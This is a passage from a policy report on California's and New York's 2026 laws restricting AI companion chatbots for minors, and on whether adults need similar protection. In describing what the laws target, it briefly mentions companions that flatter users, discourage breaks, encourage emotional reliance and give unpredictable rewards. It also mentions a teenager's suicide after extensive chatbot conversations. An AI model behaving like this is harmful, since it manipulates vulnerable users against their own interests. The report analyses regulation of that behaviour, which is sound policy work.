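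Lawmakers had considered protecting adults more. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes an early version of the bill that required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving any user rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The enacted law omits those rules. Later amendments also removed the three-hour reminders for users not known to be minors, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

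Both states passed stricter laws in autumn 2026, but only for children, and neither had taken effect by early December.

California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the law to cover some general assistants too. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July. The old rules for known minors seem to lapse in January, which would leave a six-month gap.

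GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets out the new duties in full. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and receives no push notifications. Memory of earlier conversations is off by default, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, flattering a child excessively or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. The two-hour limit applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a teenager who reaches it could open another company's app.

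Companies must also assess the risks to children before they release a chatbot. But the law defines psychological harm as severe and foreseeable harm "to a reasonable child". A company might conclude that its companion is safe because it wouldn't harm a typical child, even if it would harm one with high attachment anxiety.

New York's governor signed the state's second law on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 kinds of feature that companies may not offer to under-18s, including emotional appeals, flattery and claims of a personal relationship. The law covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. Adults can use the restricted features only after an age check, so those who refuse one will get the version without them.

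The New York law might also prevent some useful behaviour. It bans unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user. A company might be unsure, for example, whether it could offer a teenager the kind of emotional coaching that Wang tested in Guangzhou. Justine Gluck of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum points out that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, so it isn't clear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

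The law also bans using personal or health information that a child shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. This could stop a companion from exploiting a child's weak points, but also stop a company from noticing that a child has been getting worse all week. California's limit on memory has an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's does not.

The laws also differ in who can enforce them. California lets people injured by violations of SB 243 sue, and Adam's Law gives a similar right to children and their parents. Fraser and colleagues say New York's first law also lets victims sue, but New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025) lets only the attorney general enforce it, who can seek up to $15,000 a day. Under New York's second law, the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

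In effect, the laws treat two groups as vulnerable: children and people who express suicidal thoughts. Age is easier to check than attachment style, but it is a crude guide to risk. Leila, at 16, might need little protection, while Ines and Jonas, as adults, would get a crisis referral only if they wrote about suicide or self-harm. Fraser and colleagues support special protection for children but argue that vulnerability also depends on circumstances such as mental health, isolation and access to support. An adult who is coping well may become vulnerable after a divorce.

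### Adult choice and access to support

Restricting companions for adults would reduce their benefits for many people who aren't at risk. The Stanford report lists possible benefits such as less loneliness, a safe place to explore one's identity, practice at social skills and support for people with few other options. Someone waiting months for a therapist may have nobody else to talk to at night. Governments also rarely intervene when adults choose friends or partners who are bad for them.

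Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, argues for restriction in *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026). It says that replacing human relationships with companions is a high-risk use of AI, especially for young people, and that the evidence on loneliness is mixed while harmful outcomes, including suicides, are accumulating. Fraser and colleagues add that companies profit from long use while users, families and public services bear the consequences. The argument that adults can choose for themselves doesn't fully answer this point, because a user's choice also affects people who had no say in it, such as Jonas's two friends, who lost their Sunday calls.

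Participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should allow, how far companies should restrict erotic role-play for adults, and when protection becomes paternalism. The workshop report treats the overall effect of companions as an open question, but takes the position that they should help people practise human relationships rather than replace them.

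Respecting an adult's choice is harder when the adult wants two conflicting things. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. At one in the morning, Jonas wants to keep typing, but he also wants to be someone who goes to bed at midnight. A company could let him set a limit in the afternoon that he can't remove until the next day. The company wouldn't have to infer anything about his personality, and the limit would restrict only people who ask for it. This option wouldn't help users who don't think they have a problem, or users like Ines, who open the app for relief.

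Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty of care that would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. This duty could protect adults whom current laws leave out and cover features that don't exist yet. Companies would probably object that they couldn't tell in advance what they were liable for. Fraser and colleagues warn that similar pressure in the UK turned a planned duty of care for online platforms into a set of fairly specific rules.

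A duty of care could also discourage companies from finding out who is at risk. Once a company has flagged 2,300 users, harm to them is easier to foresee, even though about 1,900 of them are fine. A company that never looked could say it didn't know, unless the duty also required it to look.
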